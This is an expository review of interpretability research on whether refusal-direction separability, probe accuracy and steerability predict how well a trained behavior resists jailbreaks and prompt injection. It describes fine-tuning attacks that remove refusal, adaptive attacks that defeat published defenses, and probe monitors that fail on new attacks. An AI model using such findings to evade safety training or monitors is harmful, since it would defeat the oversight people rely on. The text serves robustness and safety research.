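# Whether measurements of a direction in a model's activations predict the robustness of a trained behavior

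## The measurements and the inference drawn from them

Developers train language models to behave in particular ways, such as refusing to help with a crime, keeping up a persona, or doing what a user means when the user's wording is poor. Researchers can often find a direction, a vector in the space of the model's internal states, that goes with the trained behavior. They can then measure how cleanly the direction separates examples, how far a push along it changes the output, and how much of the behavior disappears without it. One might infer from these measurements how well the behavior will hold on unfamiliar prompts or against an attacker. Most of the published evidence on whether this inference is sound concerns refusal, in models of 1 to 14 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download.

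Suppose a laboratory takes a base model, trained only to predict text, and trains two copies of it. One copy learns to do what its user intends, and the other learns to act on a fixed set of values, whoever is asking. The laboratory wants to know which instilled target (the behavior or disposition that training aims to give a model) took hold more firmly. It could attack both copies for a few weeks and count the failures. Or a researcher could find the direction in the activations that corresponds to each target and compare measurements of the two directions. If the intent direction separates its examples far better, and pushing the activations along it changes the output more, the researcher might conclude that the intent-following copy is more robust. The training and measurements are routine, but the conclusion needs evidence that such measurements predict robustness.

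### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens and adds its result to each token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, the model Braun studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

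The working assumption from here on is that a concept or behavior corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in this space, and that distance along the direction corresponds to how strong the concept or behavior is. Braun distinguishes a weak form of this assumption, which covers some features, from a strong form, which covers nearly all of them. Braun considers the strong form almost certainly false for current language models.

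The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. Take examples that show the behavior and examples that do not, record the activations at one layer and position, average each group, and subtract:

r = μ₊ − μ₋

For refusal, the two groups are harmful and harmless requests, and the result is the refusal direction. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that earlier work found this direction in 13 open-weight chat models. For a character trait, the result is a persona vector. The formula does not specify which layer or token position to use. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions per model and had 16 layers and 7 token positions to choose from, which gave 112 candidate directions for one behavior in one model.

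Three operations use the direction once a researcher has it. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1 and x an activation.

- The projection x · r̂ is a single number, the distance of x along the direction.
- Adding the direction replaces x by x + αr̂, where α sets the strength. A direction that researchers use in this way is a steering vector, and the slope of the change in behavior against the strength is its steerability.
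- Removing the direction, or ablating it, replaces x by x − (x · r̂)r̂. The resulting change in behavior is the ablation effect.

In two dimensions, with x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the projection of x onto r̂ is 3. Adding αr̂ with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation, which removes the component along r̂, gives (0, 4). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both edits to refusal, but only to test whether a direction is relevant. It does not claim that refusal operates through that direction.

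### Separation

Separability is how far apart the two groups of examples lie relative to their spread. One common index is d′, which Braun computes from the projections of the two groups:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(v₊ + v₋))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the two groups' mean projections, and v₊ and v₋ are their variances. If the means are 6 and 2 and each group has a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 2. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves d′ unchanged, because the difference between the means and the standard deviations all grow tenfold.

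AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random example with the behavior has a higher projection than a random example without it. A value of 0.5 means chance-level separation, and 1 means perfect separation. For two bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1, 2 or 3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, 0.92 or 0.98. Because AUROC levels off near 1 while d′ can keep rising, two targets can look equally well separated by AUROC but quite different by d′.

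A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained to predict from an example's activations which group it belongs to. Its weights also give a direction, which may differ from r. The difference in means depends only on the two groups' means, but training fits the probe's weights to all the examples, so the probe may separate groups that overlap heavily along r.

All of these numbers depend on the examples, which may differ in more than the behavior. Chang and colleagues found this problem when they computed a direction for harmfulness at the last token of each instruction. In their data, 84 percent of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that final token accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the projections. A high d′ on such examples could mostly reflect differences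 in punctuation.

### Robustness and how researchers test it

A behavior has out-of-distribution robustness if it persists on prompts unlike those researchers used to train or measure it. It has adversarial robustness if it persists under inputs or changes chosen to break it. In the two-copy case, a question in an unusual dialect would test out-of-distribution robustness, and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get a model past its safety training) would test adversarial robustness.

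The standard score under attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what its developers trained it not to do. This rate can depend heavily on who or what judges success. Chang and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label their models' answers to jailbreak prompts and found an average non-refusal rate of 0.528. They adjusted it to 0.278 after an audit against human labels.

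The source of the attacks matters even more. Replayed attacks are existing prompts, taken from a public benchmark or from successful attacks on an earlier model, that the tester runs again. Adaptive attacks are new prompts that the tester generates against the model being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses adaptively and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. Two of the defenses, one that marks off the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as little as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95 percent of the adaptive ones.

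The gap is sometimes narrower. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), on a 4-billion-parameter model, the strongest fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

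Another weakness of replay is that the result depends on the model the prompts came from. In the comparison in *SoK* (2026), even the attack that transferred best from one model to another succeeded only about 43 percent of the time on average, and some attacks did better on the new model than on the one they were built against. A low success rate on replayed prompts can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that it happens to differ from the source model.

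### The robustness of a vector and of a behavior

Much of the steering literature uses words like "robust" and "reliable" to describe how well steering works, whereas the laboratory wants to know how robust a trained behavior is. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, extracted vectors from plain prompts for 40 datasets and applied them to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that steered well on the plain prompts tended to steer well on the changed ones, though the relationship was imperfect and the steering was weaker on average. Braun found that, among 36 behaviors from the same collection, those with a higher d′ along the steering direction were more steerable.

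Both results concern the robustness of a vector, meaning whether it still steers the model on new prompts. Both projects steered finished chat models, and neither trained a behavior into a model and then tried to break it. The laboratory wants to know how robust the trained behavior is, meaning whether the copy still follows its user's intent when nobody is steering it.

A strong vector may even mean that the behavior is less robust. If adding one vector increases intent-following on nearly every prompt, subtracting it may well reduce intent-following on nearly every prompt, which would give anyone who can edit the model's weights or activations an easy way to suppress the behavior. Conversely, a model might produce a behavior by several separate routes, so that no single vector steers it well and no single attack removes it. These are only possibilities, but they mean that Braun's result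 does not directly answer the laboratory's question.

### Four levels of prediction

"The measurement predicts robustness" can mean at least four things:

- Between prompts within one model: does the model break less often on the prompts where its projection is higher?
- Between checkpoints of one training run, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the model partway through: as the measurement rises during training, does the behavior become harder to break?
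- Between models: of two models trained to refuse, does the one with the higher measurement break less often overall?
- Between targets: of two different behaviors, does the one with the higher measurement hold up better? This is the question about intent and fixed values.

A correlation at one of these levels need not hold at another, as an invented example shows. Model A has projections of 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts, and attacks on those prompts succeed 60, 40 and 20 percent of the time. Model B has projections of 4, 5 and 6, with success rates of 80, 60 and 40 percent. Within each model, projection and attack success have a perfect negative correlation. But B has a higher average projection than A (5 versus 2), and attacks on it succeed more often (60 percent versus 40). This can happen if B's activations are generally larger, or if it takes a larger projection to make B refuse.

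The best real data on this come from Chang and colleagues, who gave the same safety training to 150 models of 1 billion parameters. The base models came from 25 mixtures of pretraining data, with three separate pretraining runs on each. They also studied twelve models more closely. These came from three base models pretrained on one data mixture, each given the safety training four times with the examples in a different order. In each of the twelve, the correlation across jailbreak prompts between the projection on the refusal direction and the rate of non-refusal was between −0.78 and −0.55, after a correction for sampling noise. So within one model, the projection helps predict which jailbreak prompts the model will fail to refuse.

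They then compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and tested whether the model with the larger projection on a given prompt was less vulnerable on that prompt. The correlation depended on where they read the activations. It was 0.10 at the layer and position that worked best for ablation in each model, 0.36 at one layer and position fixed for all the models, and about 0.6 at the last token of later layers. On 72 pairs of new models, at a layer they had chosen in advance, it was still 0.575.

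Even a correlation of 0.6 does not answer the question in the third item of the list. The correlation is calculated across prompts, so a constant difference between the two models does not affect it. It concerns which prompts break one model more than the other, not which model breaks more often. In a further experiment, the team edited one model so that its standardized projection on every prompt matched another model's. The pattern of prompts that broke the edited model moved about halfway toward the agreement seen between two copies of one base model. Its average rate of non-refusal changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, because the edit left the average projection unchanged.

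Which prompts break a model and how often it breaks also seem to have different causes. Two copies of one base model, trained on the same safety data in different orders, had patterns of vulnerability that correlated at 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for copies from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. The data mixture mattered more for the overall rate, accounting for 49 percent of the variation between models, compared with 32 percent for the pretraining run and 19 percent for the order of the safety data. All three estimates had wide intervals.

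Refusal directions from two of Chang's safety-trained copies of one base model nearly coincided, with a cosine of 0.947 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), while those from separate pretraining runs were almost perpendicular, at −0.021. This supports the laboratory's plan to start both copies from one base model, although Chang's copies had the same target and the laboratory's do not. When Chang's team compared two data mixtures using one model from each, they misranked the mixtures' average vulnerability in 23.4 percent of comparisons, judged against the average of six models per mixture. Training only one copy per target, as the laboratory plans, could easily mislead in the same way.

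Comparisons across checkpoints raise a different problem because separation and the refusal rate may both rise during training, along with many other quantities. Two quantities that rise with the number of training steps will correlate across checkpoints even if neither influences the other.

Comparison between targets is the hardest case, because neither d′ nor attack success rate means the same thing for both targets. The d′ for intent-following comes from one set of contrasting examples and the d′ for fixed values from another, and a cleaner set will give a larger d′ regardless of the training. Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider plants text that turns the model against its user. Prompt injection is the natural attack on a model that follows its user's intent, and a jailbreak on one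 that holds to fixed values, so an attack success rate of 30 percent on each would not mean that the two targets are equally robust.

### The inference and its appeal

The inference being tested is that if an internal measurement is higher for one target or model than for another, the behavior with the higher measurement will persist on more unfamiliar prompts and against more attacks. A measurement that predicted robustness well enough to replace some behavioral testing could be called a robustness signature.

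Researchers want a measurement that predicts robustness mainly because activations take little work to collect. Chang and colleagues computed a direction from 512 instructions, each of which needed one pass through the model, and nobody had to judge the output. Their behavioral results needed 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, or 64,240 answers per model, even though they replayed all the prompts rather than adapting them to the model. Adaptive testing takes far more work. Nasr and colleagues cite an automated attack that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, 256,000 in all, to produce one short string of text. They found that people were still better attackers, and they recruited more than 500 of them through a public competition.

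There is also some evidence that a behavior's geometry is connected to its fragility. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter model and linked repetitive openings in the model's training refusals to refusal concentrated in few directions, which ablation removes easily. More varied openings could raise the stable rank, a measure of how many directions a set of activation differences spreads over, and made refusal harder to ablate. In that study, the refusal that was harder to ablate was spread over more directions, whereas the researcher with the two copies took a single clean direction as a sign of strength. The attack was an edit along the refusal directions, so the result is only indirect evidence about jailbreak prompts.

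## Separability and probe accuracy

The laboratory with two copies would probably compute separability first, because it takes little compute. It could report separability as d′, AUROC or a probe's accuracy, but these measures can give conflicting results when the model changes.

Imagine a probe for harmful requests whose scores form a bell curve for each class, both with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, so d′ is 2. For two normal classes of equal spread,

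AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. With d′ = 2 this gives Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. If the probe calls a request harmful whenever its score exceeds the midpoint, 1, it classifies a share Φ(1) of each class correctly, which is about 0.84.

Now suppose fine-tuning lowers every score by 1. Harmful requests still score 2 points higher than harmless ones on average, so d′ and AUROC do not change. But the harmful requests now average 1, and half of them fall below the old threshold.

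| Shift in all scores | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests passed | Accuracy at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| −2 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The last column assumes equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If the model refused only when a request scored above a fixed threshold, the same shift would end many of its refusals while AUROC stayed at 0.92. A real model may not use a single threshold, but experiments on damaged models have produced a similar result.

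### Separation after refusal has gone

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, removed refusal from six chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then checked what a probe could still detect. To remove refusal, they fine-tuned each model on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced refusal of a standard set of harmful requests from 92–96 percent to 0.

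Before the attack, the team trained logistic-regression probes at four depths on the model's last-token activations for 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. They then applied the probes, with their weights fixed, to the same prompts in the damaged model. In Llama, AUROC was between 0.892 and 0.997 in all 24 results, which covered different depths, attack sizes and training runs. Cross-validation in the intact model had given 0.958 to 0.973. AUROC was therefore about the same whether the model refused nearly every harmful request or none. Across all six models, AUROC after the largest attack varied more, from 0.750 to 0.995.

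These figures somewhat overestimate how well the probe would do on fresh prompts, because the team trained and tested it on the same 400. When they repeated the test on Llama with separate prompts, AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942. A classifier given only the words of those prompts reached 0.813, so at the low end of the probe's range, the activations added almost nothing to what the words alone provided.

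Vocabulary is an even bigger problem with some popular test data. Many studies compare AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Lee and colleagues found that words alone separate these two sets with an AUROC of 0.992, so they drew both classes from a single dataset. An AUROC of 0.99 on these sets is therefore no evidence that a model represents harm. Final punctuation caused the same problem for Chang and colleagues.

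As in the worked example, the fixed probe's accuracy fell much further than its AUROC. With the threshold from the intact model, accuracy ranged from 0.500 to 0.950 over 72 results, where guessing gives 0.5, and was at most 0.60 in 49 of them. Accuracy tended to be lower when the scores had shifted further (rank correlation −0.80).

Moving the threshold might restore the probe's accuracy. Someone monitoring a model may have no labeled harmful prompts, so Lee and colleagues set the threshold using only benign prompts, at the value that 5 percent of them would exceed. In the worked example, after a shift of −1, this rule would put the threshold at about 0.64. The probe would then catch 64 percent of harmful requests and pass 95 percent of harmless ones, for an accuracy of 0.79 instead of 0.74.

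On four of the real models, recalibrated accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97, on a test set where labeling everything benign would score 0.33. On separate prompts in Llama, recalibration raised accuracy averaged over the two classes from 0.602 to 0.713. But it made some cases worse, and it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points on a model that the team had fine-tuned on harmless data. Recalibration repairs only the probe, so the damaged model still answers harmful requests whatever the threshold. Lee and colleagues do not claim that it repairs the model.

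### Separation before safety training

Separation may exist before a model learns to refuse, as well as after it stops refusing. Lee and colleagues tested for this by comparing their aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B with the corresponding base models, which had no safety training. They gave both models in each pair identical input tokens and trained a new probe inside each model at four depths. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned ones.

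The aligned model's AUROC was higher in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. AUROC understates the difference when values are this close to its maximum of 1. At one middle layer of Llama, it was 0.944 without safety training and 0.972 with it. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, these correspond to d′ values of about 2.25 and 2.70, an increase of about 20%. Safety training therefore added some separation, but most of it was already there.

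A large d′ for intent-following might therefore mostly reflect what the base model had learned about people's intentions from text. Both of the laboratory's copies start from the same base model, so it can at least measure d′ for both targets in that model and see how much each rose during training. Lee's comparison suggests that the rise may be small even when the behavior has changed completely.

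*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), which proposes new alignment algorithms, uses the Bhattacharyya distance between the clusters of safe and harmful prompts as a measure of robustness, because earlier work had reported that this distance correlates with robustness. For two normal classes of equal spread along one axis, the distance equals d′²/8. The paper compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with several aligned versions, all of which had a larger distance than the base model.

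The two projects may disagree partly because they used different methods. *f-GRPO and Beyond* measured the clusters after reducing the activations to their two principal components, the two directions along which they vary most, while Lee's probe could use any direction. A base model might represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along a direction with little overall variation, where a probe would find it but the two principal components would miss it. Alignment training could then enlarge the difference until the principal components capture it. Neither project tested this explanation. If it is right, the distance between clusters measures how large the harmful–harmless difference is compared with other variation in the activations, and that might predict behavior better than whether a probe can find the difference.

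*Q-realign* (2026) also partly conflicts with Lee's result. It finds that fine-tuning blurs the boundary between benign and malicious inputs, and links this to weaker refusal. It also reports that in an aligned model, text decoded directly from layer 20 onward already consists largely of refusals, so the separation exists well before the output. Some blurring is compatible with Lee's numbers, since AUROC fell as low as 0.750 in some cases. But a partial loss of separation cannot explain the complete loss of refusal on Llama, where AUROC never fell below 0.82 even on fresh prompts.

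Safety training may also change a model in ways that no probe of harmful and harmless prompts would reveal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) studies separability in the weights, meaning how far one can prune the parameters that produce harmful responses without damaging benign abilities. Aligned models had much more of this separability than their pretrained versions in every family tested. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit alignment training, showed none. The paper notes that it had no controlled experiment to distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training in general. Even so, its results are consistent with safety training mostly changing what the model does with a harmful request, and adding less to its ability to recognize one.

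### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The most likely reason that separation outlasts refusal is that recognizing harm and refusing are partly distinct inside the model. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at two token positions in chat models, which use a template that adds a few fixed tokens after each instruction. At the last token of the instruction, activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. At the template tokens that follow, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. The two groupings differ when a model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

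The template tokens seem to affect whether a model refuses. When Zhao and colleagues left them out but kept the harmful instructions the same, the refusal rate fell from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama 2 7B Chat, from 98 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2 7B, and from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama 3 8B.

Steering gave further evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separate. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction also led to refusals, as one would expect if a judgment of harm feeds into the decision to refuse. But in a task that Zhao and colleagues designed to tell the two directions apart, pushing along each had opposite effects on the reply. If they were two estimates of the same thing, they should have had the same effect. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in the template test, so the separation may look different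 in larger models. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws the same distinction in discussing harmful fine-tuning, and notes that a model can keep information about harm while generating harmful responses.

On this account, Lee's fine-tuning attack left the recognition mostly in place and broke its connection to refusal. In another experiment that supports this, Lee's team ran the intact and damaged Llama models side by side and, at one layer, replaced the damaged model's activations with the intact model's. This restored refusal when the layer was about midway through the model or later. Copying only the component along the refusal direction restored little, but on OLMo 2 13B, a summary of the intact activations in a single direction could work as well as the full copy. So in at least some models, a single projection misses much of what refusal depends on.

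Jailbreak prompts may work in a similar way. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that the refusal direction stays substantially active in the middle layers of two Llama models even when a jailbreak succeeds. However, *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) found that a probe that was nearly perfect on ordinary prompts misclassified almost all harmful prompts as benign under an attack built from example conversations. Because accuracy was measured at a fixed threshold, a shift like the one in the table could have produced this result even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones. Measuring AUROC under the same attack would help distinguish a shift from a loss of separation.

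In the laboratory's case too, a model can represent what its user means and still act on something else. A probe that separates prompts by the user's intention measures that representation, but the laboratory wants to know how the model acts. The laboratory would come closer to measuring this if it labeled its examples by what the copy did, just as Zhao's second grouping is based on refusal instead of harmfulness.

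### Probes on kinds of attack they have not seen

Labeling by outcome does not solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They combined 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods, such as altering the spelling of the request or telling the model how to begin its answer. They report 10,800 attempts, although 300 times 35 is 10,500. They tested five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and used an automatic grader to decide which attempts succeeded. Each probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

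When the training and test prompts came from the same 35 attack methods, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on three models and at least 70 percent of the time on the other two, on data with equal numbers of successes and failures. The team then took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time, training on the rest and testing on the missing one. Average accuracy was typically under 70 percent, and accuracy on many held-out methods was below the 50 percent that guessing would give.

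Ministral 8B was the exception, with probes of every kind transferring better than on the other models. Kirch and colleagues describe it as lacking safety fine-tuning, and it was the easiest of the five to jailbreak: the median attack method succeeded 26 percent of the time, against 2 to 10 percent on the others, and the best method succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Anyone using probe transfer as a sign of robustness would therefore have chosen the model that was easiest to jailbreak, but one such model is not enough to draw a general conclusion about how probe transfer relates to robustness.

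Chang and colleagues found that projection correlates with refusal within single models. That correlation may not hold for the next attack method, which is the one that matters for adversarial robustness.

Probes that classify requests as malicious or benign also lose accuracy outside their training distribution. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracy above 98 percent for every combination of model and dataset when the test prompts came from the training distribution. On other data, accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points. The paper takes the drop as a sign that the probes had learned superficial patterns.

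A probe can fail to transfer because it learned superficial patterns, or because the property lies along a different direction in the new data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, AUROC was 0.80 to 0.97. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did worse on three other question sets, with an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model.

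On a fourth set, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probe gave AUROC values of 0.18 to 0.47. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tended to score incorrect answers higher than correct ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information needed to separate correct from incorrect answers. The new probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA (the absolute cosine was 0.08).

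Training on several datasets together greatly improved AUROC on a dataset left out of training. For Qwen2 7B, the average rose from 0.660 to 0.905, and all five instruction-tuned models of at least 1 billion parameters ended between 0.73 and 0.91. Three smaller GPT-2 models barely improved. Cho and colleagues could not tell whether size or lack of instruction tuning was the reason, because every small model in the study was a base model.

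The same remedy might not work for jailbreaks, because most of Kirch's probes did poorly on new attack methods even after being trained on many others. A probe's 98 percent accuracy on its own examples gives the laboratory little reason to expect the same accuracy on a question in an unusual dialect. If the probe fails there, the laboratory still does not know whether the trained behavior failed too.

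### Directions that read and directions that steer

The direction that best detects a behavior may not be the one that controls it, so a researcher who finds an accurate probe can go wrong by assuming that its direction will also work for steering.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first is the sum of the concept's value, which is 0 or 2, and two independent noise terms with variances of 4 and 1. The second contains only the noise term with variance 4, which might reflect the length of the request, for example, if length affects both coordinates. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference in means is (2, 0). Along that direction, the standard deviation is √5, d′ is about 0.89, and AUROC is about 0.74.

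A good probe can do better by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the larger noise. Its direction is (1, −1), its d′ is 2, and its AUROC is 0.92. This is the best direction for detecting the concept, but it is at 45 degrees to the direction along which the classes differ. A steering push of length 1 along it raises the first coordinate by only 0.71. The push also lowers the second coordinate by 0.71, which may disturb something else, since that coordinate contains nothing about the concept.

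Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They defined a family of directions that runs from a near-optimal probe to the difference in means:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ reduces the effect of Σ. The direction tilts away from noisy ones when λ is small, as in the example, and points along the difference in means when λ is very large.

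They measured detection by AUROC. A direction could score higher on steering just by disturbing the model more, so they compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

In all six combinations of three models and two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment), the best probe was not the best steering direction. Detection worked best at small λ, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference in means. Steering worked best much closer to the difference in means. In a sweep over ten layers, the ordering was the same in 59 of 60 cases.

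How well the best probe steers compared with the difference in means depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent better than the difference in means. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. For whether the model knows the answer to a question, the probe steered almost as strongly as the difference in means in two of the models and less strongly in the third.

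Braun measured d′ along the steering direction itself, which may be why d′ predicted steerability. A laboratory that reports the accuracy of its best probe is measuring separation along a different direction. For example, one target could have an AUROC of 0.98 along the probe direction but be barely separated along the difference in means used for steering, while another has an AUROC of 0.93 along both. The first target would then rank higher by the probe but lower by the steering direction.

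Detection and steering also differ in how well they transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps from each model's activations to every other model's, then used the maps to transfer both kinds of direction. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91 percent of the new model's own above-chance AUROC. A transferred difference in means kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Part of that gap came from the ceiling on AUROC. When the scores were converted to d′, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79 percent and did better in 9 of 12 cases. Being able to detect a concept in the same way in two models is therefore weak evidence that steering would affect them similarly.

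### When a readable direction fails to steer, and when it works

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its stack of layers four times for every token. From the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be correct, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens.

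Kirin also tried to make the model answer correctly more often by steering it with directions from earlier probes. He chose the direction in seven ways, including the probe's weights, the difference in means between successful and unsuccessful answers, the gradient of a probe's score, and three small trained adapters. Adding the directions changed the model's output, but no method consistently changed its success rate on held-out questions. One adapter, trained by reinforcement learning, raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

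The evaluations were small, and Kirin did not steer with the probe that had scored 0.758. Steering might also be expected to work less well here than with refusal. A model can be more or less inclined to refuse, but a correct answer to a logic question requires the right steps, and adding a single direction to the activations may not supply them. A probe can detect signs that the reasoning is going badly even if the direction it reads does not cause the problem.

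Cho and colleagues found a correctness direction that did steer the model's answers. They added their probe's weight vector to the activations of Qwen2 7B Instruct while it answered 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions. Steering lowered the error rate from 56 percent to 52 percent at the strongest push toward correctness and raised it to 61 percent at the strongest push away, a swing of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction produced a swing of −0.8 points. Across six models, including Qwen2, the swing ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

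So a probe's direction can influence behavior, and the comparison with random directions suggests that disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. But although the probe distinguished correct from incorrect answers in this model with an AUROC of 0.94, the strongest helpful push along its direction lowered the 56 percent error rate by only about 4 points. TruthfulQA may also be an unusually favorable test, since its wrong answers are popular misconceptions and the model may often represent the right answer as well.

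Kirch and colleagues found that the probes with poor transfer between attack methods could still be used to change the model's behavior. Edits guided by nonlinear probes nearly doubled the attack success rate when applied in one direction, and reduced it about as much as safety fine-tuning did when applied in the other. Edits guided by linear probes had smaller and less reliable effects. A probe can therefore find something that affects whether attacks succeed and still be useless for forecasting the model's robustness to a new kind of attack.

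### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Researchers studying grammar in language models questioned what a probe's accuracy means well before anyone applied probes to refusal. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the activations. A probe might learn to label words as nouns or verbs by memorizing the label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could learn that "walk" goes with the label "verb" without using anything the model represents about the word's role in the sentence.

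Their remedy was a control task. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so any success must come from the probe's own ability to memorize. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A hypothetical probe that scores 97 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones has a selectivity of 7 points. Another that scores 95 and 70 has a selectivity of 25 points, so it is better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes had higher selectivity on part-of-speech tagging than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

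A test on whole prompts needs a different control, because nearly every prompt is unique and a probe trained on random labels would learn nothing that applies to new prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task when inserted into another run. States from early positions work more often than states from late ones, so a probe might do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For refusal, one could shuffle the labels among harmful and harmless prompts that end in the same token, which would show how much of a probe's AUROC comes from final punctuation.

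Kirin's study shows how much a neglected baseline can matter. His probe beat token confidence by 0.243 in AUROC, but some of that lead may have come from question difficulty, since hard questions are more likely to get wrong answers. On a second set of 1,164 questions, he gave the baseline a few facts about each question, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. Adding the probe's activations then improved AUROC by only 0.053, with an interval that included zero. When he compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed, the probe still scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time. The equivalent test for refusal would compare pairs of requests that differ as little as possible except in whether they are harmful.

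Even a perfectly controlled probe shows only that information is present. The model may not use what the probe can decode, and Kirin cites Hewitt and Liang and later work by Elazar and colleagues on this point. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed a direct test called amnesic probing. The researcher removes from the activations whatever lets a linear probe decode the property, lets the model continue from the edited activations, and checks whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the model was not relying on that information, however accurately the probe had decoded it.

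Cho and colleagues erased the correctness direction in five models, after which AUROC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.51. This is evidence, as they say, that the direction is necessary for detection. But they measured only what a probe could still read, and didn't test whether the models gave more wrong answers, as an amnesic test would have.

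## Steerability and its variation across inputs and prompts

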